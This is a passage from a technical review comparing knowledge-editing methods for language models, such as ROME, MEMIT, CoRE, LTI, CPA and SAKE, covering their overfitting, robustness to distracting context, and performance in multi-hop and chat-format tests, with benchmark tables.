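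A likely reason is that MEMIT searches for a separate target for each edit. One search might find a vector that produces "Steve Jobs" and another a vector that produces "Reed College", but both prompts have a similar key at "Microsoft". The edited matrix can return only one vector for a given key, so it returns a compromise between the targets. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by running one search for a single vector that suits all the prompts.

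### Distracting prefixes and a penalty on differences

*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* introduces CoRE, a version of MEMIT meant to keep the old answer from returning. CoRE replaces MEMIT's random prefixes with 15 sentences, five built around the subject, five around the old object and five around the new object. For example, when the edit changes Michael Jordan's sport to soccer, the search has to find a vector that makes the model answer "soccer" even after a sentence about basketball.

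CoRE also adds a penalty to the loss for differences between the hidden states that these prefixes produce:

L_prefix = (λ / LD) Σₗ Σᵢ<ⱼ ‖hᵢ(l) − hⱼ(l)‖²

Here hᵢ(l) is the hidden state at layer l with prefix i, L is the number of layers in the penalty, and D is the number of entries in each state. With 15 prefixes, each layer has 105 pairs to compare. In Llama-3-8B, the penalty covers the 28 layers above the edited one. The search writes the same vector in every context, so the penalty mainly affects how later layers process that vector. Larger values of λ tended to lower success on the edit prompt alone, but preserved more of the model's general abilities.

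The next table shows the separate effects of the new prefixes and the penalty after 1,000 edits. The scores for edited facts use the strict rule for generated text.

| Test | Llama-3: MEMIT | New prefixes | Prefixes and penalty | Mistral: MEMIT | New prefixes | Prefixes and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt alone | 90.9% | 92.7% | 92.4% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.3% |
| After a sentence naming the old object | 46.4% | 49.8% | 55.4% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 63.0% |
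| After a sentence about a neighbour of the old object | 72.7% | 80.1% | 83.1% | 71.0% | 74.2% | 79.8% |
| Paraphrases | 73.2% | 79.1% | 79.7% | 72.3% | 71.8% | 77.1% |
| Other subjects | 34.7% | 35.3% | 34.8% | 25.9% | 24.2% | 25.6% |

Both parts of CoRE, the new prefixes and the penalty, improved results when distracting sentences came before the prompt. On Mistral, the new prefixes alone did not improve paraphrase scores, which rose only when the penalty was added. Scores on other subjects hardly changed on either model.

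Some test sentences name the same three things as CoRE's training sentences, so the fairest test uses sentences about neighbours of the old object. On that test, success rose by about ten points on Llama-3 and nine on Mistral. Much of that gain may come from a stronger edit in general. On Llama-3, CoRE raised the new object's average probability from 70.6% to 89.7% after sentences about a neighbour of the old object, and from 78.0% to 92.1% after random contexts. About three quarters of the first increase therefore appears even without distracting sentences.

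A strong edit can do well on these tests and still damage the model. On Llama-3, EMMET succeeded in 90.5% of cases when a sentence about a neighbour of the old object came before the prompt, a higher rate than CoRE's. But EMMET scored only 14.7% on other subjects, and the model's average score on five tests of general ability fell from 49.9% to 7.4%. With CoRE, that average fell only to 47.6%.

The gains also depend on the model and the dataset. On GPT-J, CoRE raised the success rate when a neighbour of the old object preceded the prompt from 69.3% to 76.7%, but PMET, a variant of MEMIT without CoRE's prefixes or penalty, reached 76.6%. On ZsRE, CoRE raised paraphrase success by 1.4 points on Llama-3, left it unchanged on Mistral and lowered it by 0.7 points on GPT-J.

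The paper attributes CoRE's robustness partly to the edited model attending less to the distracting word. However, the difference from MEMIT is very small. The old object's neighbour received the most attention of any word in the context in 57.8% of cases after CoRE and 59.1% after MEMIT.

CoRE uses its new prefixes to compute both the key and the target vector, so its results don't show which of the two improved. Computing one with the new prefixes and the other with MEMIT's usual ones would separate the effects. CoRE also doesn't test other questions about the edited subject, where a stronger edit could easily make the model more likely to answer "soccer" incorrectly.

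### Imitating a model that reads the new fact

An unedited model can often use a new fact given in its prompt. For example, if the prompt begins "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs", the model can continue "Microsoft was founded by" with "Steve Jobs". Zhang and colleagues' method, Learn the Inference (LTI), uses this behaviour as a pattern for the edit.

LTI first runs the unedited model with the "Imagine that" sentence before the edit prompt. It records the hidden state at the subject's last token in a later layer, and the model's prediction at the end of the prompt. The search then looks for a shift δ that reproduces both without the added sentence. Its loss has three parts:

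L = λ · KL( S_δ(p) ‖ S(c + p) ) + β · KL( P_δ(· | p) ‖ P(· | c + p) ) + α · (1/N) Σⱼ −log P_δ(o* | xⱼ + p)

Here c is the "Imagine that" sentence, p is the edit prompt, and S is the subject's later hidden state, which LTI treats as a probability distribution. P is the model's prediction, and the subscript δ marks the run with the shift added. The last part is the usual reward for predicting the new object after random prefixes.

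The middle part penalizes too much confidence in the new answer. For example, if the unedited model gives "Steve Jobs" a probability of 80% when its prompt contains the new fact, an edit that raises this probability to 98% would increase the divergence, even though it would better satisfy the usual objective.

Zhang and colleagues added LTI to ROME and MEMIT on three models. They kept λ at 0.0625 and β at 0.0325 throughout, but used a different α for most combinations of method and model. Each cell gives the result without LTI, then with it. The middle two columns show results on other questions about the edited subject.

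| Method and model | α | Probability of the new object | Correct answer ahead of the new object | Success on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-J | 0.0625 | 54.15% → 10.18% | 6.77% → 28.38% | 99.27% → 96.27% |
| MEMIT, Llama-2-7B | 0.125 | 39.09% → 9.06% | 23.36% → 47.60% | 96.80% → 91.71% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 0.125 | 22.68% → 7.39% | 25.98% → 38.21% | 92.73% → 90.16% |
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 0.15 | 35.39% → 19.05% | 21.83% → 30.79% | 96.27% → 92.10% |
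| MEMIT, GPT-J | 0.25 | 33.45% → 19.96% | 17.69% → 29.91% | 95.23% → 91.03% |
| ROME, Llama-2-7B | 0.35 | 21.82% → 14.30% | 45.63% → 57.42% | 93.60% → 89.42% |

LTI makes the new object much less likely on questions where it is the wrong answer, but it doesn't restore the original model's behavior. After ROME with LTI, GPT-J still finds the new object more probable than the correct answer on most of these questions, whereas the unedited model ranks the correct answer higher on 80% of the full set.

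LTI reduces the new object's probability more when the weight α is smaller. The reduction is 81% at α = 0.0625, 77% and 67% at 0.125, and 34% at 0.35. A smaller α gives the two imitation terms more relative influence, so this pattern suggests that the constraints themselves reduce overfitting. However, the results come from different models and methods, and varying α on one model would be a better test.

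Zhang and colleagues' ablation also suggests that the constraints help. Without the term for the final prediction, the results were about as bad as plain ROME's, probably because there was again no limit on how far the search could raise the new answer's probability. Without the term for the subject's state, LTI still improved on ROME, but by less. Changing the layer at which LTI compares the subject's states made little difference. On all four overfit tasks, LTI with ROME also did better than ROME with added facts about the subject, and it needs no extra training prompts for each edit.

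On multi-hop questions, LTI mostly lowers the probability of the new object, a wrong answer such as "Steve Jobs", and does not make the correct answer more likely. With ROME on GPT-J, LTI cuts the new object's probability from 41.03% to 11.12%. But the correct answer's probability also falls slightly, from 17.96% to 17.17%, and the probability of the old answer, such as "Harvard", rises from 3.65% to 6.43%. The same pattern appears in all six combinations of method and model. This does not fit Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that less overfitting improves performance on complex tasks.

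Success on paraphrases also falls in all six cases, by 2.6 to 5.1 points, which Zhang and colleagues consider an acceptable tradeoff. LTI also depends on the model's ability to use a fact in its prompt, so it may work poorly if the model relies on what it learned in training instead. It is not clearly the best way to reduce overfitting, since Ye and colleagues later got better results by lowering MEMIT's learning rate.

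### Fitting the relation's state first

*Causal Path Alignment* introduces a method of the same name (CPA) that changes the objective for the subject's vector. CPA first finds a hidden state at the end of the relation that leads to "Steve Jobs", then looks for a subject vector that produces that state.

In the first phase, the subject's vector stays as it was. The search adjusts the hidden state h at the last relation token, "by" in "Microsoft was founded by", at a layer above the edited one. It minimizes

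L₁(h) = (1/N) Σⱼ −log P(o* | h, xⱼ + p) + λ · KL( P(· | h) ‖ P(· | h₀) )

where h₀ is the original state. The KL term, with a weight of 0.0625, keeps the new state close to the original in its effect on predictions. The result is a target state h*, which the paper calls an anchor.

In the second phase, h* stays fixed, and the search adjusts the subject's vector v to reproduce it:

L₂(v) = ‖F(v, p) − h*‖

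F(v, p) is the state the model computes at the last relation token when the subject's vector is v. ROME then writes the resulting vector into the weights as usual.

The second loss has no term for "Steve Jobs", so a vector that promotes the name in every context lowers this loss only if it also produces the right state at "by". In GPT-J, the match also sets 4,096 targets, one for each entry of h*, compared with the forty log-probabilities counted for the ordinary loss in the theory section. This leaves the search less freedom to choose a bad vector, although the match is only approximate and all the targets still come from one prompt.

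The paper's mathematical argument for the two phases starts from the product rule:

P(o*, h | v) = P(o* | h, v) · P(h | v)

It then replaces P(o* | h, v) with P(o* | h), which assumes that the subject's vector has no further influence on the answer once the relation's state is known. This assumption isn't guaranteed to hold in the edited model, because more than half of GPT-2 XL's layers lie above the anchor and can still attend directly to "Microsoft". The argument therefore explains the design but cannot prove that the design removes the shortcut.

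The evidence that it reduces the shortcut is fairly strong. The next table compares ROME, ROME with LTI and ROME with CPA on other questions about the edited subject. The first group of scores, where higher is better, comes from the benchmark based on CounterFact.

| Model | CounterFact score: ROME | LTI | CPA | New object's probability on EVOKE: ROME | LTI | CPA | Correct answer ahead on EVOKE: ROME | LTI | CPA |
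|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 45.7% | 57.2% | 72.2% | 39.1% | 17.7% | 5.7% | 21.6% | 31.4% | 36.5% |
| GPT-J | 52.8% | 82.5% | 83.5% | 53.1% | 9.0% | 7.8% | 6.1% | 32.5% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.7% | 84.6% | 92.2% | 16.6% | 4.5% | 0.8% | 42.6% | 52.8% | 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.9% | 78.1% | 84.5% | 18.1% | 16.4% | 6.9% | 45.3% | 59.8% | 62.8% |

CPA does better than LTI in every comparison, though only slightly on GPT-J. It lowers success on the edit prompt from 99.8% to 96.2% on Qwen2.5-7B and by about one point or less on the other models.

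As with LTI, reducing the probability of the wrong answer does not always increase the probability of the correct one. On Qwen2.5-7B, CPA reduces the new object's probability from 16.6% to 0.8%, but the correct answer's probability also falls, from 9.3% to 8.5%. The correct answer's probability also falls slightly on GPT-2 XL, but rises on the other two models.

An ablation shows that both phases are necessary. With only the first phase, the score on the same question about other subjects fell to roughly 20% to 35%. This is expected because "founded by" also appears in questions about Amazon and Apple. RETS, an earlier method that writes its edit at the last relation token, has a milder version of this problem. On GPT-2 XL, it kept the correct answer ahead on 61.4% of EVOKE's questions, far more than CPA, but on Qwen2.5-7B its score on other subjects was 42.7%, compared with 82.2% for ROME.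 CPA avoids this problem by using the relation's state only as a training target and writing the edit at the subject.

The method also works with other editors. On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised MEMIT's CounterFact score on other questions about the subject from 64.7% to 90.6%, and AlphaEdit's from 65.0% to 88.9%. Success on the edit prompt fell from 100% to 93.8% for MEMIT and 92.0% for AlphaEdit. Because the weight formulas stayed the same, these gains are further evidence that the search for the vector causes much of the problem.

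The effect on the return of the old answer is less clear because the main results include no paraphrases. In a separate test with 200 prompts on GPT-J, anchor layers that gave better results on other questions about the subject gave worse results on paraphrases. The paper suggests that a deep anchor is tied too closely to the exact words of the edit prompt.

The ZsRE results are a stronger reason for caution about CPA. On GPT-J, ROME succeeded on 99.9% of edit prompts and 94.2% of paraphrases, compared with 87.1% and 71.0% for CPA. In a ZsRE question such as "What is the citizenship of Lionel Messi?", the relation comes before the subject. The vector at "Messi" cannot change the hidden states of earlier words, so the state that CPA tries to control may not be where the model combines the subject and relation.

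CPA takes about 20.1 seconds per edit on Qwen2.5, compared with 19.2 seconds for LTI and about 15 for ROME. It uses the same peak memory as ROME, 34.1 GB on the 7B model, because it runs its two phases one after the other.

### Limiting attention to the subject

Wang and colleagues found that some attention heads focus too much on the edited subject, so they add a penalty during the search for the target vector. The method selects a head if the trial vector raises its attention from the edit prompt's last token to the subject's last token above that of every head in the same layer of the unedited model. The penalty is the KL divergence between the original and new attention weights, summed over the selected heads and averaged over the prefixed prompts.

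The table gives their results for single ROME edits, first without the penalty and then with it. The first two columns show how often the correct answer is more probable than the new object.

| Model | Other questions about the subject | Another subject after a statement of the new fact | Success on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 11.94% → 27.75% | 30.42% → 49.35% | 99.58% → 96.36% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.38% → 47.67% | 52.21% → 58.51% | 99.52% → 96.90% |
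| GPT-NeoX | 15.11% → 34.89% | 8.84% → 34.95% | 98.75% → 96.13% |

The penalty uses only the edit prompt, yet it improves answers to different questions. This suggests that excessive attention on the edit prompt is a useful sign that a vector will cause errors elsewhere. However, the penalty leaves most of the damage in place. Before editing, GPT-J ranked the correct answer higher on 79.7% of the other questions about the subject.

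Applying the penalty to selected heads worked better than applying it to every head, which fits the idea that an edit needs some change in attention. Wang and colleagues also varied plain ROME's learning rate, number of steps and KL weight on GPT-J. None of these changes balanced confidence in the new fact with correct answers elsewhere as well as their method did. This partly answers the concern that their method did better only because they allowed it a longer search.

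Success on paraphrases fell by 0.7 to 3.6 points for all three editors tested (ROME, MEMIT and PMET) on all three models. Wang and colleagues argue that near-perfect paraphrase scores partly result from the fault they want to correct, since a model can achieve them by predicting the new object whenever the subject appears.

### Targets from many phrasings

SAKE and REACT change hidden states at inference and leave the model's weights unchanged, so they test a different kind of target. But they also have an advantage over ROME, because they can apply the edit to some prompts and not others.

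For SAKE, Scialanga and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 100 paraphrases of each fact, and added prompts about its consequences when they tested those. They ran every prompt through the model with and without an instruction that makes it give the new answer, and recorded the final layer's hidden state at the last token. This produces one cloud of states for the old fact and another for the new one. SAKE then fits a linear map between them:

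m(h) = Ah + b

The matrix A and vector b make the average and spread of the old cloud match those of the new one. SAKE measures each incoming prompt's distance from the centre of the edit's training prompts and applies the map only if that distance is below a threshold.

On 2,000 CounterFact edits, SAKE raised success on paraphrases from ROME's 73.7% to 84.9% on GPT-2 XL, and from 68.2% to 82.0% on Llama-2-7B. On other questions about the subject, it scored 58.4% against ROME's 39.4% on GPT-2 XL, and 56.9% against 29.9% on Llama-2-7B. On the same question about other subjects, it was slightly better than ROME on GPT-2 XL but about eight points worse on Llama-2-7B.

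The number of phrasings does not by itself explain the gain on paraphrases. When Scialanga and colleagues used the same prompts but added the average difference between the two clouds to every state, paraphrase success was only 35.5% on GPT-2 XL and 40.7% on Llama-2-7B. The map can change each state by a different amount and in a different direction, whereas ROME adds multiples of a single shift.

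SAKE does better on other questions about the subject mainly because of the distance test. If the test correctly classifies a question about Microsoft's headquarters as unrelated to the edit, the unedited model answers it. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that SAKE has found a representation of the new founder that later layers would use correctly for every question.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REACT*, also build their edit from many prompts. They collect hidden states from 512 pairs of prompts that represent the situation before and after the edit. They use principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, to summarise these states, and a small trained layer to turn the summary into a shift r for each layer of the model. REACT then changes a hidden state h to

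h′ = h + α · sign(h · r) · r

but only if a separate classifier judges that the prompt concerns the edit. The number α is learned and sets the strength of the change.

REACT's training loss rewards the new answer on prompts about the edited fact and penalizes any change to the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. Unlike ROME, REACT trains on direct examples of where the edit should have no effect. Zhong and colleagues report that it reduces overfitting on nearly all of EVOKE's measures. REACT combines a new way of finding the shift, extra training data and a classifier, so this result does not show how much each contributes.

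### Whether any remedy fixes both failures

The next table compares how the remedies affect whether the new answer appears in the wrong place and whether the old answer returns. A dash means the experiments did not test that effect.

| Remedy | Other questions about the subject | Paraphrases | Text that favours the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added paraphrases | worse | better | – |
| Added facts about the subject | better | – | – |
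| CoRE | – | better on CounterFact, little change on ZsRE | better |
| LTI | better | slightly worse | – |
| CPA | better | much worse on ZsRE | – |
| Attention penalty | better | slightly worse | – |
| SAKE | better | better | better |

SAKE is the only remedy with evidence of improvement in all three columns, and its evidence in the last column comes from the prompts that dispute the edit. But SAKE does not write a vector into the weights, and much of its improvement on other questions about the subject comes from its distance test. No remedy that keeps ROME's or MEMIT's way of storing a fact has been shown to correct both failures.

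The measured losses on paraphrases with LTI and the attention penalty are small compared with the gains. On GPT-J, LTI lowers ROME's paraphrase score by three points and the new object's probability on other questions by 44 points. But both paraphrase scores only compare the new answer with the old one, so the real loss could be larger, especially after text that favours the old answer.

The two goals do not have to conflict, since the shift (4, 1, −1) met both in the linear example. Using CoRE's prefixes together with true facts about the subject could supply information about both goals in a single search. Testing that combination on EVOKE's questions and CHED's distracting sentences, with the same learning rate and stopping rule as plain MEMIT, would show whether one vector can meet both goals in a real model.

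## Tests in chat format

Most of the results so far come from completion tests, which give the edited model a fixed text and compare the probabilities of possible next words or check a short continuation. Chatbot users instead ask a question and read whatever the model writes. Ye and colleagues argue that completion tests make edited models look worse than they are, because the tests don't let a chat model write the reasoning it would normally write before answering.

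### Multi-hop questions in an ordinary chat

To test this, Ye and colleagues made one edit at a time and asked the edited models EVOKE's 822 multi-hop questions, such as "What famous food is associated with the city where Spike Hughes originates from?" They put each question in the model's usual chat template, which marks the user's text and the assistant's text. They did not instruct the models to reason step by step.

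Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored each reply from 0 to 5 for "factuality", which here means reasoning from the new, false fact. A reply scores 5 if it uses the new fact and completes the second step. It scores 3 if it mixes the new fact with the old one or barely carries out the second step, and 0 if it relies on the old fact, rejects the new one or is empty. The table gives the averages, rescaled to 0–100, next to the completion results for the same questions.

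| Model | Chat score: unedited | ROME | MEMIT | New object ahead of the correct answer in completion: unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 8.4 | 49.6 | 47.4 | 9.3% | 44.2% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 6.3% | 32.6% | 43.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 64.6 | 57.6 | 14.2% | 40.5% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 65.8 | 60.8 | 5.5% | 30.2% | 28.6% |

The unedited models score below 10, so most of the score after editing must come from the edits. The replies also read fairly naturally. On a separate fluency scale, ROME lowered Qwen3.5's score from 98.4 to 90.2, though Llama-3.1's fell further, from 97.4 to 77.4.

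Human raters scored 100 of the replies using the same rubric, and their scores were close to the judge's. Their average for factuality was 3.17 out of 5, compared with 3.21 for the judge, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.88.

Some of the questions are weak tests, however. One edit changes an official language from English to German, and the question is which language family that language belongs to. Ye and colleagues present the answer "West Germanic" as a success, but English is also West Germanic, so only the reply's mention of German shows that the model used the edit.

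### What completion tests miss

Ye and colleagues contrast the chat scores with completion tests, where the new object often beats the correct answer. After a ROME edit to Qwen3.5, this happens on 67% of other questions about the subject. But the chat test uses multi-hop questions, and on those the rate in completion tests is only 30%.

Even that figure is weak evidence of whether the model uses the new fact. The unedited Qwen3.5 passes the completion comparison on about 94% of multi-hop questions, because it only has to rate "cheesesteaks" as more likely than "Philadelphia" as the answer to a question about food. The chat test does provide evidence of this, because the model has to connect Hughes with Philadelphia and then name a food from there.

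### Stating the new fact and reasoning from it

Ye and colleagues explain the chat results by what they call compositional generalization. They treat each relation as a function that takes a subject and returns an object. In the running example, the edit changes one value:

φ_founder(Microsoft) = Steve Jobs

The model already has φ_university(Steve Jobs) = Reed College. It has also learned a general procedure, C, for breaking a question into steps and combining the results:

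answer = C(φ_founder, φ_university; question)

If the edit installs the first value and leaves the second function and C intact, the model can reach "Reed College" even though the edit never involved a question about universities. This partly avoids non-identifiability, because the first reasoning step is close to the edit prompt.

In a completion test, the model must give the final answer immediately, so it has to do both steps in a single pass through its layers. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this can fail, called "hopping too late", in which the later layers lack the intermediate result needed for the second step. The paper's remedy, Redundant Editing, raised accuracy on two-hop questions by at least 15.5 percentage points, almost doubling it, but somewhat reduced specificity and made the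 wording less natural. In a chat, the model can write "Steve Jobs" first. Those words then pass through every layer as ordinary text, with a key of their own, so the model can look up Jobs's education in the usual way.

On this account, even a badly overfitted vector can do well in the chat test. A vector that promotes "Steve Jobs" whenever Microsoft comes up supplies the first step needed to answer a multi-hop question. For example, after a ROME edit to Qwen1.5-0.5B, the new object beats the correct answer on 96% of completion prompts about the subject's other properties, yet the model scores 49.6 in chat. A high chat score is evidence that the edit is useful for multi-hop questions, but not that its value vector is free of overfitting.

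### Evidence for the account

Ye and colleagues used a language model to classify the correct replies from Qwen3.5, and found that 81.3% of those from the ROME-edited model and 75% of those from the unedited model worked through the first step and then the second. Others gave the final answer directly, or gave it first and explained it afterwards. The analysis leaves out incorrect replies. If those contained written steps equally often, the steps would not explain why some replies succeed.

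The scores are also close to all-or-nothing. For ROME on Qwen3.5, 56.7% of the replies scored 5 and 24.2% scored 0, so the average of 65.8 is not a success rate. We would expect this split if replies that start from Jobs end at Reed College and replies that start from Gates end at Harvard. The rubric accounts for some of the pattern, since it gives 0 to any answer based on the old fact, however well the model reasons.

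The zeros also show that the old answer can return in chat. In one published example, the output of a MEMIT-edited Qwen3.5 states the new fact, then retracts it and gives an answer based on the original fact.

The comparison between models is weaker evidence. Ye and colleagues rank the four models by general ability, in the order of the table, and the chat scores for ROME and MEMIT rise in the same order. But Mistral-7B's place above Llama-3.1-8B is doubtful. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, the closely related Llama-3-8B beat Mistral on four of five tests of general ability. If the two models swapped places, the scores would no longer rise steadily. The models also differ in size, family and training, so four of them are too few to show that reasoning ability causes the improvement.

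On Llama-3.1, fine-tuning scores only 17.8 in chat, against 55.0 for ROME, although both succeed on every edit prompt. This is probably because fine-tuning damages the facts needed for the second step, since it makes the new object rank above the correct answer on 92% of questions about other subjects. ROME leaves most of those facts intact. MEND, which relies on a second network, has the lowest intrusion rate on other questions about the edited subject (26%) but also the lowest chat score (9.6). Success in chat therefore seems to depend more on preserving facts about other subjects than on keeping the new answer out of other questions about the edited subject. However, MEND also fails more paraphrases than ROME, which could explain part of its low score.

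Step-by-step reasoning does not help every editing method. *EngramEdit* (2026) compares eight methods on 3,000 questions from the MQuAKE benchmark that take two to four steps to answer, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The instruction improved accuracy for EngramEdit, which stores new facts in embeddings that particular word sequences activate. It reduced accuracy for three other methods, including a form of fine-tuning, whether the questions took two, three or four steps.

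### Free-form tests with worse results

An edit does not always look better when the model writes freely. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual scoring with more realistic question answering. The usual scoring feeds the model the earlier tokens of the correct answer and cuts its output to that answer's length. In the realistic version, the model receives an instruction with the question and generates its own answer, which another language model judges.

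For ROME on Llama-3-8B, success on the edited questions fell from 99.6% to 82.0% on ZsRE, and from 98.7% to 69.1% on QAEdit, a set of ordinary questions that the model originally got wrong. But on CounterFact's paraphrases, the score rose from 42.2% to 49.1%. The usual tests can therefore either overstate or understate an edit's success.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) report much worse results in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. They made 100 separate ROME edits to a version of Llama-8B trained to write long chains of reasoning. The edited model gave the new answer to only 36% of the edited questions. On questions that used the new fact in another way, such as through an alias or a reversed relation, it was right 18% of the time, up from 4% before editing. When a retrieval method put the new fact in the prompt instead, the scores on the same tests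 were 85% and 42%, so the model could use many of the facts when it read them.

Ren and colleagues observed that the edited model often began with the right token but returned to the old fact as it reasoned. The opposite happens in Ye and colleagues' successful replies. Written reasoning lets a model build on the edit, but also gives it repeated chances to recall what it learned in training. The dataset alone probably does not explain the low score, since ROME did far better on ZsRE in Yang and colleagues' tests. But Ren and colleagues limited replies to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off some long reasoning before the answer.

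Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, also found that edits worked poorly in open-ended use. They used AlphaEdit to implant false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, such as the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F. When asked for recipes, estimates and explanations that depended on these claims, the edited model mostly failed to apply them. These results are hard to compare with Ye and colleagues' because each claim came with several paragraphs of detail, which Slocum, Minder and colleagues had to split into many single-sentence edits. Many of the questions also never mention the claim, so the edited key may not appear at all.

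### Distracting text in the user's turn

Chat format can also make the old answer more likely to return. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* compares two ways of presenting CHED's distracting sentences to Llama-3-8B. One places the sentence directly before the edit prompt as plain text. The other uses the sentence as the user's message and starts the assistant's reply with the edit prompt. For example, the user mentions a new iPhone case, and the reply begins "Tim Cook is employed by". In both versions, the strict rule is applied to the next 10 tokens.

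The table shows MEMIT's success rates for contexts linked to the old object and for two controls.

| Context | Plain text | User's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence about a neighbour of the old object | 86.5% | 73.9% |
| Same, with a random word in place of the neighbour | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Random context | 92.4% | 87.4% |

Moving the distracting sentence into the user's turn lowers success by 12.6 points. Moving a random context there lowers it by only 5 points, so the chat format alone does not explain the larger drop. Replacing the related word with a random one raises success by 11.3 points in the user's turn, compared with 1.7 in plain text. Success also falls for CoRE, the version of MEMIT trained with distracting prefixes, from 93.8% to 84.9%.

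The new object's average probability falls by 6.7 points when the distracting sentence moves to the user's turn, and by a similar 6.2 points when a random context does. The chat format therefore seems to reduce the model's confidence in the new answer whatever the user says, while the related word makes failure more likely.

The paper suggests that chat models pay extra attention to what users write because of how developers train them. The attention measurements fit this explanation. In the MEMIT-edited model, the distracting word received the most attention in 59% of cases, which rose to 70% when the sentence was moved to the user's turn. But the share also rose in the unedited model, from 62% to 69%, so the increase comes largely from the model and not the edit. As in the plain-text tests, a change in the key could also cause some of the damage.

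### Why the two chat results are compatible

The two experiments test the edited model under very different conditions. Ye and colleagues' questions contain nothing that favours the old answer, and the model writes its reply from the beginning. The CHED test is still a completion test, but inside a chat template. The user's message points towards the old answer, and the researchers write the start of the reply, so the model has to complete the fact at once.

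The same edited model could easily show both results. Asked about the food of Spike Hughes's city, it might write that Hughes came from Philadelphia and then mention cheesesteaks. But after a user has been talking about the Thames, it might complete "Spike Hughes originates from" with "London". Under the compositional account, such a distraction could spoil a whole chain of reasoning, because every later step depends on the first. Putting a CHED sentence before a multi-hop question would test this directly.

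### Other questions about the subject

Ye and colleagues used the chat template only for multi-hop questions. They tested the subject's other properties only by completion, so their chat results do not show whether the edited model would still answer "Steve Jobs" if a user asked when Microsoft was founded.

The improvement on multi-hop questions may not carry over to a question about a founding date, because "Steve Jobs" is not a step towards the answer. A chat model might still avoid the error, since it can answer in a full sentence, where a person's name would make no sense as a date. It might also build the new object into its description of the subject. Ye and colleagues present one such reply as a success. The edit changed the original language of *Mariana Pineda*, Federico García Lorca's Spanish play, to Tamil. The model correctly lists places where Tamil is an official language, but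 it also calls the play a Tamil epic poem.

Researchers could make a simple chat test by rewriting EVOKE's 458 prompts about other properties as questions. The judge would need to record separately whether each reply gives the correct answer, gives the new object, or makes some other false statement about the subject. Running the same questions on the unedited model would show which errors the edit had caused.
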